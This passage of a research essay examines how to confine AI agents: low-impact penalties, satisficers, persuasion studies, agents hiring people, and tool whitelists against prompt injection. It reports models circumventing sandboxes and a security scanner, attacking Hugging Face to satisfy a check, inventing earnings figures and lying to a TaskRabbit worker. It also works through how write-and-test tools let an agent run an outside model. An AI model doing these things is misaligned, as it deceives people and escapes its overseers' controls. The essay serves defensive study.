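When the AI is off, a backup system sends a random message, which has some chance of exactly matching the AI's message, O. The penalty now compares a world in which the AI sent O with one in which O appeared by chance. Whatever people do in response to O happens in both worlds, so it cancels out. If the AI also broke into a computer or secretly built a subagent, that would happen in only one world, and the penalty would apply. This blocks the AI's other routes to influence and confines the risk to the output, but Armstrong and Levinstein are explicit that it doesn't make the message safe.

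For delegation by recommendation, the exemption cancels the penalty's effect. If the operator is as likely to build the planner on a random message's advice as on the AI's, R is close to 0 for the recommendation. Recommending the planner then scores about 9.4 again, while the schedule scores about 8.7, so the agent recommends the planner. A low-impact goal with an exempt message therefore still needs a restriction on what the message can be. The two limits complement each other reasonably well, because the penalty discourages the agent from going round the list and the list narrows the one route that the penalty does not cover.

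A second remedy exempts an announcement of success instead of the message. In the paper's example, the AI recommends one of a thousand stocks, and people announce afterward if that stock beat all the others. A random pick would do so one time in a thousand. The AI is then penalized for differences between the world in which its pick won and the world in which a random pick won by luck. In the warehouse case, the announcement might be "nine or more parcels arrived on time". That sometimes happens on an ordinary good day without a new planner, so a new planner would stand out and the recommendation would incur a penalty again. This seems the better of the two remedies for preventing delegation, but it works only for tasks that could plausibly have succeeded without the AI, which are not the tasks where an oracle is most useful.

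Low impact also brings back the question of which goals an agent preserves. The AI calculates the penalty R with its own probability estimates, so a careless definition of R might let it change the penalty by changing the part of itself that makes those estimates. Armstrong and Levinstein point out that an agent tends to alter any goal that isn't a utility function, and R isn't one. A series of low-impact AIs could also have a large impact together. Armstrong and Levinstein can patch this problem by making each AI indifferent to the others, but they remark that patching stops when people run out of objections, which doesn't mean the design is safe.

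Arbital adds that an agent of this kind tries as hard as it can to reduce its impact, which makes it more likely to exploit any subtle flaw in the impact measure. A better agent, according to Arbital, would have a low impact and also not optimize very hard. One candidate for the second property is the quantilizer, proposed by the AI researcher Jessica Taylor. It aims only for a random outcome from, say, the best 1%, so it is less likely than a satisficer to build a stronger optimizer.

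### What AI models did in 2026 when something blocked them

Nobody has built an ideal satisficer, but companies have begun to publish how their models behave when a restriction keeps them from finishing a task. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they ran into the limits of a sandbox. A newer model, trained to work on its own for very long periods, often kept trying and sometimes looked for ways to act outside the sandbox.

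In one test, OpenAI told the model to post its results only to an internal chat service, but the benchmark's public instructions said to post them on GitHub. The model followed the public instructions and spent an hour getting past the sandbox to do so. In another case, it got past a security scanner through a series of steps that could each look acceptable alone. OpenAI paused access to the model, trained it to remember instructions better over long runs, and added a monitor that reviews a session as a whole. OpenAI then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks.

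Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, objected that this controls the environment but leaves the model's motive unchanged. A model that looks for a hole in its sandbox and fails to find one has already gone wrong, and a more capable successor will find more holes. Mowshowitz doubted that the model had forgotten it was supposed to stay inside. The objection is good and much the same as Armstrong's from 2015, though Mowshowitz accepts monitoring as one of several layers of defense.

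The closest parallel to a menu with no acceptable option is the July attack on Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents were taking a test of 898 cybersecurity tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on an unauthorized message board during the incident. The agents rarely gave up, even on tasks that appeared impossible, and some turned to riskier strategies as they spent more effort. The figures are consistent with the warehouse example, but they don't isolate the effect of having no permitted way to succeed. Hard tasks also keep agents working for longer, which gives them more time to find a message board.

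Another finding from the same investigation is harder to reconcile with the optimistic view. Most of the agents had already obtained the correct answer to their task by cheating. They had also read that the public version of the test checks how an agent finds the answer, and many went on attacking Hugging Face for days to satisfy that check. OpenAI's own version had no such check, so the extra work gained them nothing.

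A bounded agent could make the same mistake, because it stops when it *estimates* that it has reached its threshold. Suppose a pass is worth 1, a fail is worth 0, and the agent thinks its answer has a 60% chance of passing. With a threshold of 0.5 it stops, but with a threshold of 0.95 it keeps going, even if the answer was already good enough. A permitted option that reaches the target is therefore of little use if the agent doubts that the option is good enough.

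Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups a number of cases short of outright attacks into four kinds: running commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, reaching data behind a fee or an access token, and getting round limits in a tool for fetching web pages. Anthropic considered the real-world impact minimal. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, the company attributes most of this behavior to persistence, in that its model Claude worked around restrictions when it couldn't finish a task as given.

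Some of the cases look more like mistakes. Evaluators asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to stop before the final submission of a form, but it submitted the form several times because it expected another confirmation page. The same model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police about an unsolved homicide while working through example tasks on random web pages. Search Engine Journal reports that its instructions ruled out logging in and sharing personal information but didn't mention submitting forms. An enforced list of permitted actions, rather than forbidden ones, would have blocked the tip if it left out submitting forms. The case therefore supports whitelists, but it has little to do with whether an agent looks for a way round them.

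In other cases the model's written reasoning shows that it had noticed the restriction. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, describes an agent that a government website had blocked. The agent questioned several times whether its actions were ethical, then got past the block and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. An automated grader marked some of the resulting answers correct. Yoshua Bengio, whom Forlini quotes on the Hugging Face attack, thinks training may have rewarded successful cheating in that case, because a scoring program that doesn't detect cheating still rewards the result.

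If Bengio is right, these models learned to get round restrictions because it had worked before. The agent in the warehouse example has no history of cheating and delegates because of a threshold and a short menu. Designers who removed every reward for cheating would therefore address only the first cause.

The reports also don't show how common the behavior is. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* quotes OpenAI's warning that the incidents are individual instances and don't reflect how often its models misbehave. In one of them, a model used access keys without permission, still couldn't retrieve some earnings figures, and made them up. By contrast, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a search of transcripts from recent internal evaluations. The search found no case of a model breaking through the boundary to reach outside resources in evaluations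 run inside the company's own sandbox tools, although models did make use of sandboxes that people had misconfigured. Another Anthropic investigation, into more serious security incidents, found that Claude tended to disregard evidence that it was on the real internet, so in those cases the model may not have understood what its limits were protecting.

The reports show that some current models will work around a restriction to finish a task, sometimes after noting that they may lack permission. They provide little evidence about ideal satisficers, because nobody gave these models a threshold or checked whether a permitted action would have met it. An experiment could do both by giving the same agent the same task with and without an acceptable permitted option, then counting its attempts to get around the restriction. It could also include what OpenAI calls a safe exit, by letting the agent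 report that it can't finish and counting that report as good enough. The warehouse agent would then have an acceptable option when no schedule reaches 9. But if a report of failure counts as 9, a satisficer may also report failure on a day when a permitted schedule would have delivered 9.1.

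## Whether people will do what the agent cannot

The warehouse agent could recommend a stronger planner but couldn't build one, so its plan depended on the operator. The recommendation reaches the agent's threshold of 9 if the operator agrees at least half the time, because 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 8 = 9. Whether delegation is worthwhile to such an agent therefore depends partly on how often people follow AI systems' recommendations. An agent can get people to act for it by giving advice that they routinely follow, by persuading them, or by hiring them. A restriction that prevents one of these may not prevent the others.

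### Advice without persuasion

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) comes close to testing a one-bit oracle. In the experiment, 420 psychology students answered 30 two-choice questions on subjects such as physics and probability, and rated their confidence in each answer. They then revisited five of the questions. Some students discussed them with an AI model, while others saw only a line naming one answer as correct, with no reasons. The fifth question was always one that the student had answered correctly and with high confidence (95% on average), and the AI always backed the wrong answer.

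Students who saw only the single line switched to the wrong answer 17% of the time, even though the line carried one bit, gave no argument and contradicted something they were almost sure of. People that confident would switch about 2.5% of the time by chance, according to the formula Jones and colleagues use.

The AI's record mattered when students could see it. When they learned the right answer after each question, 25% followed the false line after four true ones, but only 6% did so after four false ones. Without this feedback, the figures were 19% and 16%. The proof sketch against a yes-or-no oracle assumed that a run of correct answers would earn people's complete trust. Four correct answers earned far less trust than that, although they made students much more likely to follow a false answer than four incorrect ones did.

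Operators usually consult an oracle about things they don't know, which should make them easier to lead than these students. In five experiments, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the color of a team's uniform. The researchers chose a model that got almost all of these questions wrong. Participants could always decline to answer. In the first experiment, people without AI declined 36% of the questions, while people who could consult the model declined 6%. When advice appeared unasked, the share declined fell from 35% to 1%. In an experiment that also measured confidence, access to the model cut the share of correct answers from 28% to 10% and raised average confidence from 30 to 76 out of 100.

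This matters for delegation because an operator who says "I don't know" will often leave things as they are. If advice makes that response rare, operators will act when they would otherwise have waited.

People can tell good advice from bad, but not very well. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI was right 75% of the time. With one interface, participants accepted 68% of its correct recommendations and 56% of its wrong ones. With another, they accepted 77% and 65%, so they were more compliant but not much better at spotting mistakes. Expertise helps somewhat. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with members of the public on decisions about teaching. When the AI's label was wrong, the tutors were wrong 66% of the time and the public 75.5%. Some of them would have been wrong anyway, but people who saw no AI suggestions did significantly better.

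All these participants only answered questions, without changing anything in their lives. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung et al., 2025) tracked 2,302 people in the UK for two to three weeks after a 20-minute conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o. Of those who had discussed their health, career or relationships, 75.6% said they had since followed its advice. More than 60% said so even when the advice was consequential, hard to reverse or time-consuming.

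These figures are self-reported, and 59.5% of a control group that had only chatted about hobbies also reported following advice. The difference of 16 percentage points better measures what the advice sessions added. The advice was also mostly sound, so following it was often reasonable. Still, nobody had told the model to be persuasive, and the operator's 0.7 chance of agreeing in the warehouse example looks realistic for ordinary advice.

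Some evidence suggests that people care about reasons. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment in which people seldom adopted an AI's moral advice if the AI justified it badly. But a yes-or-no answer includes no justification to criticize, and the students who followed a single line had no reasoning to assess.

Shortening the agent's output therefore doesn't stop people from carrying out its answers, which is also how those answers can become self-fulfilling. The designers have to restrict what the answers refer to. If every allowed answer is a delivery schedule, an operator can follow the agent's advice every day without building a planner.

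### Chess with an adviser who may want you to lose

Chess is convenient for studying this problem because the advice can be one move from a short list. A typical position has about 35 legal moves, so naming one takes about 5 bits. Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues (2020), in *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety*, proposed giving a player an oracle that is far stronger at chess and designed to make the player either win or lose. The player knows the probability of each but not which oracle is giving the advice. The researchers would train both oracles and an AI player together, then see when the player learned to ignore advice. Ignoring it whenever the chance of a friendly oracle fell below 40% would be a worse sign for using powerful oracles than ignoring it only below 20%.

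The hostile oracle has to recommend moves that look good but turn out badly later, because the player would notice terrible moves and stop listening. The friendly oracle also has trouble winning the player's trust, since the best move may look strange to a weaker player, and the hostile oracle could say anything the friendly one says to prove its good intentions.

A simpler game shows why someone might follow an oracle that is probably hostile. One of N doors hides a prize, and the oracle knows which. A player who must open a door has a 1/N chance of winning by picking at random, so following the oracle is better whenever the chance that it is friendly exceeds 1/N, or about 3% with 32 doors. Miller and colleagues expect similar reasoning to apply in a nearly lost game of chess, where a player has little to lose by taking suspicious advice.

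The answer changes if a door can hide something worse than nothing. Suppose the prize is worth 1, one door hides a disaster worth −100, and the player may leave every door shut. A friendly oracle names the prize and a hostile one names the disaster. If p is the probability that the oracle is friendly, the expected value of following it is p − 100(1 − p), which is positive only when p is above 100/101, or about 99%. Leaving the doors shut protects the player here. Participants in the film experiments gave up a similar option when AI advice was available.

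*Deception Chess* reports on a version of the chess game played with human advisers. An amateur played against a computer with help from three other amateurs, one honest and two deceptive. They discussed the moves in a group chat for about two and a half hours. The player won but was 70% confident that one of the deceivers was the honest adviser.

That deceiver had mostly suggested good moves to build trust and planned to betray the player later, but the computer played so badly that the game ended before he could. He once tried to discredit a strong-looking move by inventing a danger to the queen, but the danger turned out to be real, so his lie saved the player from a serious mistake. Near the end, the honest adviser recommended a winning sacrifice, which the player rejected as suspicious.

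The player judged the moves rather than the advisers. He found it easier to tell whether a suggested move improved his position than to think of a good move himself, and he played cautiously because he knew someone was lying. This is mildly encouraging for people who have to use untrusted advice. But the organizer held only two games, the advisers could argue freely instead of just naming a move, and they weren't much stronger than the player, whereas a superhuman adviser might find moves whose faults no amateur could see.

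### From role-plays to randomized trials

For years, the best-known evidence that an AI could persuade people to release it from confinement came from role-plays. Starting in 2002, Yudkowsky played a confined AI in text conversations with volunteers who acted as its gatekeepers. The gatekeepers could win by refusing to let the AI out, but by Yudkowsky's account, the AI won three of five games. The players agreed to keep the transcripts private, so others can't examine what persuaded the gatekeepers. The games show that some people who expected to refuse gave in, but five informal games with a few self-selected players can't show how often this would happen.

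Researchers now have much better evidence about persuasion, though mostly on less dramatic questions. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025) reports an experiment in which 900 people debated either a person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had personal information about its opponent, it was more persuasive than the human debaters in 64.4% of the comparisons that didn't end in a tie. The odds that the opponent would agree more strongly afterwards were 81% higher than with a human debater, with a margin of error from 26% to 161%.

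Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 models on 707 political issues with 76,977 people in the UK. On a 0-to-100 scale of agreement, people who talked with GPT-4.5 ended up about 10.5 points closer to the model's side than a control group. The most effective strategy was to supply a lot of facts and evidence. Tailoring the conversation to the individual added less than one point. Methods that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

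In the same trials, a single 200-word message from GPT-4.5 had about two-thirds of the effect of a conversation. Preventing an agent from replying to people therefore removes only about a third of its influence if it can still write a long paragraph.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) limited the length and speed of an AI's replies in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Without these limits, their models were more persuasive than champion debaters, even after the debaters had practiced against the AI and studied its methods. The AI wrote almost 300 words per reply in less than a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' pace and length, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. But those debaters moved opinion by 9.7 points, so the limited AI kept about 70% of its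 original effect. It was still about as persuasive as an expert human, which is considerable influence.

A fixed menu limits persuasion much more, because the agent can't supply its own facts, answer objections or flatter anyone. Jones and colleagues found that flattery was the strategy most closely associated with success. In their experiment, confident students switched to the wrong answer 42% of the time after a conversation, compared with 17% after the single line. When students had already seen the AI be right four times, the figures were 67% and 25%.

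These rates come from students answering physics questions, so applying them to warehouse operators is only an illustration. At 67%, recommending the planner is worth 0.67 × 10 + 0.33 × 8 = 9.34, which passes the threshold. At 25% it is worth 8.5, which is below both the threshold and the 8.7 of the best original schedule. In this example, limiting the agent to a single line would remove its reason to recommend the planner, whether it is a satisficer or a maximizer.

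That result depends on an operator who starts out strongly opposed. In an earlier experiment by Jones and colleagues, students felt unsure about the final question, with an average confidence of 21%. After giving four correct answers, the AI convinced 95% of them in conversation. Even after four wrong answers, with feedback each time, it convinced 61%. When students judged why an unreliable adviser had been wrong, they rated honest error and deliberate deception about equally likely, although the researchers had told the model to deceive them. An operator might therefore notice that an agent gives bad advice without suspecting that the bad advice is deliberate.

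### From a changed opinion to an action

Shifting someone's opinion by 10 points on an agreement scale is much less than getting them to start an AI system. A person can move from 45 to 55 on nuclear disarmament without doing anything about it. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments, with 14,779 people in the UK, that measured actions as well as opinions. AI models asked people to sign real petitions, and the researchers counted a signature only if the person went to a separate page, entered their name and email address, and submitted the form. Conversations that lasted seven minutes on average raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

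The methods that changed opinions most differed from those that produced the most signatures. Giving facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the least effective of eight strategies for getting people to sign. Trials that measure only opinions therefore can't reliably predict what people will do, and may overestimate or underestimate the effect on action.

The extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported the cause. Similarly, the laboratory directors had designed a research system before they consulted their oracle. An agent that wanted the system running would only have to get them to do something they already favored. Persuading a skeptical operator to build a planner from scratch is probably much harder.

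People also give up money and information. In a later experiment, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues let participants donate any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. A conversation with an AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence over a control group, compared with about 7 pence for a conversation with a professional fundraiser. King's College London's *AI Chatbots can be exploited to extract more personal information* (2025) reports that chatbots designed to extract personal data got people to reveal up to 12.5 times more of it. Information is closer to what an escaping agent would need, because a password or an access key can let it carry out the remaining steps itself.

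Starting a capable AI system may take no more effort than signing a petition, since someone with an account can do it by typing a sentence. But unlike someone signing a petition, an operator who starts an unauthorized system breaks a rule and may lose a job or cause serious damage. None of these trials asked people to do something that they had clear instructions to refuse. Yudkowsky's gatekeepers did have that instruction, but nothing real depended on whether they followed it. A new trial could give trained operators a rule against launching other systems, along with a harmless system that they could launch, and compare how often they launch it for an AI that can converse and for one that can answer only yes or no.

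### Agents that hire people

An agent with money can pay people to act for it instead of persuading them. In the standard example, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, tested early versions of GPT-4 for dangerous abilities before OpenAI released the model in March 2023. The model needed to get past a captcha, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs, so it contacted a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs. According to Boing Boing's *GPT-4 hires subcontractors to get around captcha* (2023), the worker asked whether it was a robot. GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker helped.

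ARC's own record suggests that the agent showed less initiative than it might seem. The evaluators gave GPT-4 the overall objective and the login details for TaskRabbit, told it that it couldn't solve captchas, and gave it the task of getting help. *How the Alignment Research Center Maligned GPT-4*, a critical reading of that record, explains that a model that needed help with a captcha could pay a worker because of what ARC had provided. Although the test doesn't show that GPT-4 would have thought of hiring someone, a worker who suspected the truth did go ahead after a short, false explanation.

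RentAHuman opened on February 1, 2026, as a marketplace where AI agents can hire people for physical tasks, so agents no longer needed to use a site built for people. According to Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’*, people list their skills and hourly rates and receive cryptocurrency once they finish a job. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026) argues that the marketplace removes an obstacle that security planning has relied on. Finding a human accomplice used to require personal contacts or secretive online forums, which was slow, but a program can send the request on RentAHuman automatically.

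Demand for such work was lower than the publicity suggested. Semafor's *AI agents turn to humans for manual labor tasks* reported more than 11,000 job ads, including one for counting pigeons in Washington at $30 an hour, but the number of ads doesn't show how many jobs were completed. Landes, in *Rent-a-Human*, noted that the site claimed more than 70,000 registered people when researchers could find only 83 visible profiles. One offer of $40 to collect a package attracted 30 applicants, but the package remained uncollected. In Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026), a reporter looked for work on the site and earned nothing. Artificial Studio (2026) describes an investigation by the German newspaper *Die Zeit*, for which a researcher analyzed the platform's unprotected internal data, and concludes that claims of agents managing human labor on a large scale were untrue.

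Some agents did get people to work for them. Semafor describes one that was helping to run a convention, noticed that the beer was running low and paid a person to deliver more. RentAHuman says in its profile at Y Combinator, a startup investor, that its marketplace now supports live projects, including data collection for AI and robotics companies and a laundromat with an AI manager, but it doesn't give the number of completed jobs. The evidence shows that agents can hire people for simple errands, but not that they can do so reliably or that anyone has hired a person to start another AI system.

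Such a job would be easier than most on the site. An agent with internet access can often start another model itself, so it would need a person mainly where a service requires a captcha, an identity document or a bank card. A worker could open the account in a few minutes and might never learn what it was for. At $30 an hour, ten minutes of work costs $5. Workers on RentAHuman already expect to take orders from an AI, so the agent wouldn't have to lie about being one.

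Denying an agent money and access to payment systems would stop it from hiring people this way, but not from asking for favors. The petition experiments show that some people will do a small task because an AI asked, and the donation experiment shows that some will even give money. An agent with an email account could ask a colleague of the operator to open an account "for the warehouse project", and the colleague might see nothing unusual in the request.

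The designers would also have to control whom the agent can contact and what it can write. A fixed menu of actions does both if none of them sends a message to outsiders, and a sandbox does both if its only output goes to the operator. Under either measure, the operator could still hire someone on the agent's advice, so the agent's access to workers again depends on what it is allowed to recommend.

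### Reviewers, delays and second opinions

A reasonable objection is that a careful organization won't let one person act alone on an AI's answer. It can require several approvals, wait before acting and check the answer with another system. Most of the experiments tested individuals who had little time and no colleagues to consult, so their results probably overstate how easily an agent could influence such an organization.

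Several reviewers can catch many more wrong recommendations than one can, if they judge independently. Participants using one of the interfaces in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* accepted 56% of wrong recommendations and 68% of correct ones. If three independent reviewers accepted recommendations at those rates, and any one of them could block a recommendation, they would let through about 18% (0.56³) of the wrong ones but also only about 31% (0.68³) of the correct ones. Vetoes therefore reduce errors, but when reviewers can barely tell good advice from bad, most of the reduction comes from rejecting more advice in general.

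The reviewers may not be independent either, particularly if they consult similar AI systems. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answered questions with AI help. The AIs misled teams that had started with the right answer 1.7% of the time, a far lower rate than for individuals, but the rate rose above 10% when the AIs gave the same wrong answer. When a team started with a wrong answer and one AI confirmed it, the team failed to adopt available correct advice 64.5% of the time. A second opinion is therefore most useful from a source that is unlikely to make the same mistake.

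Organizations can protect that independence by having people decide before they see the AI's answer. Miller and colleagues suggested this for chess. The player would choose a move before hearing the oracle's advice, and could then play only that move or one the oracle proposed. Anyone watching could see when the oracle had changed a decision. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reports better accuracy from collecting human and AI judgments separately and then combining them, so the advice can't influence the human judgment at all.

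Rewards for accuracy have a smaller effect. Marcoccia and colleagues paid people 10 cents for each right answer and charged them 10 cents for each wrong one. When the AI's advice appeared automatically, these payments doubled the share of correct answers from 7% to 14% and raised the share of questions people declined from 1% to 7%. But with the same payments and no AI, people declined 39%. The stakes were tiny, and a professional reviewer who could lose a job might be much more careful.

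Delays help against persuasion because its effects fade, though slowly. A month after a conversation with GPT-4o, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues could still detect between 36% and 42% of the original change in opinion. In the later experiments with expert persuaders, the average shift fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 by the time the researchers contacted people again, typically ten months later. Few operators could wait that long for an answer about deliveries. A delay of a day or two still gives people time to consult others and test the proposal, which may help more than the fading over that time.

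Feedback was the most effective remedy in the experiments by Jones and colleagues. It cut the success rate of a consistently wrong AI in conversation from 48% to 21%, and the success rate of a consistently wrong single line from 16% to 6%. Feedback works by exposing an adviser that is often wrong, so it can't expose an agent that gives good advice until it recommends a stronger optimizer. Students who saw that an AI had been right were the most likely to follow it when it was wrong.

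Even the recommendation to delegate may be correct. The stronger planner would deliver all ten parcels, so reviewers who ask only whether the recommendation would work should approve it. They also have to ask whether following it would start a system that keeps optimizing after the ninth parcel arrives. That question is easy to answer when the entry reads "build a stronger planner", but when it reads "consult supplier 7", somebody has to call the supplier and find out what software it uses.

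## Whether code and permitted tools reopen a closed list of actions

When an agent only recommends a supplier, the operator can phone that supplier before following the advice. Such checks are harder when the agent acts for itself through tools, which are functions such as "search emails" or "run tests" that software carries out at the agent's request. Designers can restrict the agent to a whitelist of tools, but a tool with a harmless name may still be able to start another optimizer, especially if it runs code.

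### How a tool whitelist works

The large language model (LLM) in an AI agent produces only text. To act, it writes a tool call, which names a tool and gives the values to use with it, called arguments. A separate program reads the call and either carries it out or refuses it. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes such a program. Each of its rules allows or forbids calls to one tool under stated conditions. The program checks the "forbid" rules first, then the "allow" rules, and refuses any call that matches neither, returning an error message so the agent can try something else.

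In one example, a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that arrived by email. The tasks are to summarize the user's recent emails and post the summary to the user's own account on Slack, a workplace chat service. The rules allow the agent to read the 20 most recent emails and to send Slack messages to that one account. One of the emails contains a planted instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. The model may follow it and propose a call to the "send email" tool, but no rule allows that call, so the program blocks it.

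A tool whitelist doesn't rely on the model's judgment to refuse an action. Like Armstrong and O'Rourke's list of permitted answers, it works whatever the agent's motives are, provided that every action passes through the checking program. Not every setup guarantees this. For example, Progent can be installed without changing the agent, but then it can't check the agent's built-in tools.

### Why one command can permit more than ten

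The number of entries on a list is a poor measure of what the agent can do. Ten commands without arguments give it ten actions, and choosing one conveys about 3.3 bits. A single tool that accepts 100 characters from a 32-symbol alphabet permits 32¹⁰⁰ = 2⁵⁰⁰ different calls, so one call can carry 500 bits, as much as a hundred answers from a 5-bit oracle. If the tool runs its input as a program, the agent can do anything a program can do on that computer, which may include calling another AI model.

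*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) compares several lists of permitted actions for an assistant that finds and organizes a user's files. With a full command line, the assistant can do every task the paper considers, but it can also delete large numbers of files by accident. An assistant allowed only `find`, a standard command for locating files, can still run arbitrary code unless the system checks the arguments carefully, because `find` has an option that launches another program for each file it locates.

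Two commands that are harmless separately can also do harm together. An assistant limited to `find` and `mv` could locate confidential documents and move them to a public network drive. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' safest list contains only complete commands that the designers wrote beforehand. This restriction removes most of the flexible searching that made an LLM useful for the job, and the designers have to do most of the work.

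### Delegating with three ordinary tools

Suppose the warehouse agent's designers ask it to improve the delivery software and give it three tools. It can read a file, write a file in the project folder, and run the project's tests, which are short programs that check whether the software works. The list doesn't include "start an agent", "open a web page" or "run a program". The agent could nevertheless delegate as follows:

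1. It reads the project files and finds the access key that the software uses for an online AI service.
2. It writes a new test that sends the delivery data to a powerful model, asks for the best possible schedule and saves the reply in a file.
3. It runs the tests, which starts the model.
4. It reads the file and adopts the schedule.

The checking program would approve all four calls. An agent that can only read and write can't execute anything, and one that can only read and test can execute only code that was already there. But an agent that can both write and test can run programs it has written, even though the designers left "run this program" off the list. Keeping the agent out of the test folder wouldn't solve this, because tests run the rest of the project's code, which the agent has to be able to change.

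The L × L problem arises with tools as well as answers. Twenty tools form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, and designers who approve each tool separately have examined none of these combinations.

Whether the new test can reach another model depends on where it runs. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, runs commands in a sandbox, and OpenAI's documentation says the same limits apply to test runners and other programs the agent starts. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, network access is off by default and the agent can typically write only in its own workspace. With those settings, the test could not contact the AI service. For its own use of Codex, OpenAI permits connections to a list of expected destinations and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. This also keeps the test from reaching another model if no permitted destination offers a suitable one.

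Even without a network, the agent could write an optimizer and run it as a test. Ten delivery stops have 10! = 3,628,800 possible orders, and a short program can try them all in a minute or so. That search is much harder than choosing among three ready-made schedules. This optimizer is harmless, but only the sandbox would contain a more dangerous one.

If the list includes email, the agent can also ask someone else to act for it. In *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues warn that this may make fixed restrictions less effective as agents improve, and recommend limiting agents to monitored channels. They also doubt that existing sandboxes can hold highly capable agents.

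### Designs that resist planted instructions

Much of the recent work on restricting tools addresses prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in an email, web page or other material that an agent will read. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think general-purpose agents built on current language models are unlikely to resist these attacks reliably, so they propose limiting what agents can do.

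Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' strictest design is the **action-selector pattern**. The model translates a request into one or more predefined calls and never sees the results, so instructions planted in them can't influence it. A customer-service chatbot, for example, might only be able to retrieve a link to the customer's last order or direct the customer to the password settings. Because the model can only choose from a fixed list of calls, the design would also prevent delegation if no call on the list could start an optimizer. They argue that the pattern is secure and describe its drawbacks, but don't measure either.

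CaMeL permits much more. A privileged model sees the user's request but no outside data, and writes a program that specifies which tools to call and in what order. A quarantined model reads the outside data but has no tools. A third component runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and can check security rules before every call. An instruction planted in the outside data can't add a step to the program, but it can still alter the text of a message or determine which of two planned steps the program takes.

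Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, tested CaMeL by running 949 attacks against each of five models in systems where one agent assigns work to others. On average, 12.9% of the attacks succeeded without CaMeL and 0.2% succeeded when every agent used it. The benefit varied widely between models, since without CaMeL 36.1% of the attacks succeeded against GPT-4.1 and none succeeded against GPT-5.5. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that cleverer attacks might still work on GPT-5.5.

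This protection lowered the agents' success rate on 112 tasks from an industrial maintenance benchmark by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and by 13.4 for the two strongest models. Most failures occurred because the privileged model had to commit to a plan before seeing any data and couldn't add steps that later proved necessary. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL's task performance as comparable to unprotected agents', which seems too generous for this kind of work.

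The attacks that still succeeded all happened when one agent passed work to another. In a demonstration, a coordinating agent asks a database agent for information about job applicants, summarizes it, and tells a notification agent to send the summary to a colleague. The database contains a planted instruction to email the information to an outside address. The first two agents handle this text only as data and follow their plans. But the coordinator includes the text in its message to the notification agent, which treats the whole message as a trusted request and emails the information to the outside address.

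The group of agents was not secure, even though each agent was secure by CaMeL's standard. Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions about what users can request, any such group with at least one untrusted source of data has this weakness. Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data through separate channels. It stopped every attack in the test but reduced task success by a further 3.2 points on average.

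**Progent** keeps the whitelist and adapts it to the task. A language model writes the first set of rules from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. A solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, then compares the sets of calls that the old rules P and the new rules P′ allow. If

A(P′) ⊆ A(P),

where A(P) is the set of calls allowed under P, the new rules permit nothing that the old ones didn't, and they take effect automatically. Any other change needs approval.

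Shi and colleagues found that Progent cut successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0% on one benchmark and from 70.3% to 3.9% on another, with little effect on task success. In these tests, a simulated careless user approved every proposed expansion. On the first benchmark, careful human review reduced successful attacks to zero, and only 6% of the proposed changes needed approval. These figures aren't directly comparable with CaMeL's, because most of the Progent experiments used the older GPT-4o.

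The formula guarantees that the set of allowed calls never grows without approval, but it doesn't measure what those calls can do. If the old rules allow ten commands and the new ones allow only "run this program", the solver correctly reports that the set has shrunk, even though the agent has lost very little ability. Someone still has to decide which calls are dangerous. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) makes the related criticism that Progent's guarantees depend heavily on policies being correct and complete, and that people easily make mistakes when writing them by hand.

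CaMeL's plans raise a similar difficulty because they are code. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that the plans' restricted form of Python still has features that make a program's behavior hard to analyze in advance. It recommends a simpler language in which every loop has a fixed limit. A checker could determine more about such plans, for the same reason that it can determine more about a tic-tac-toe program than about an arbitrary one.

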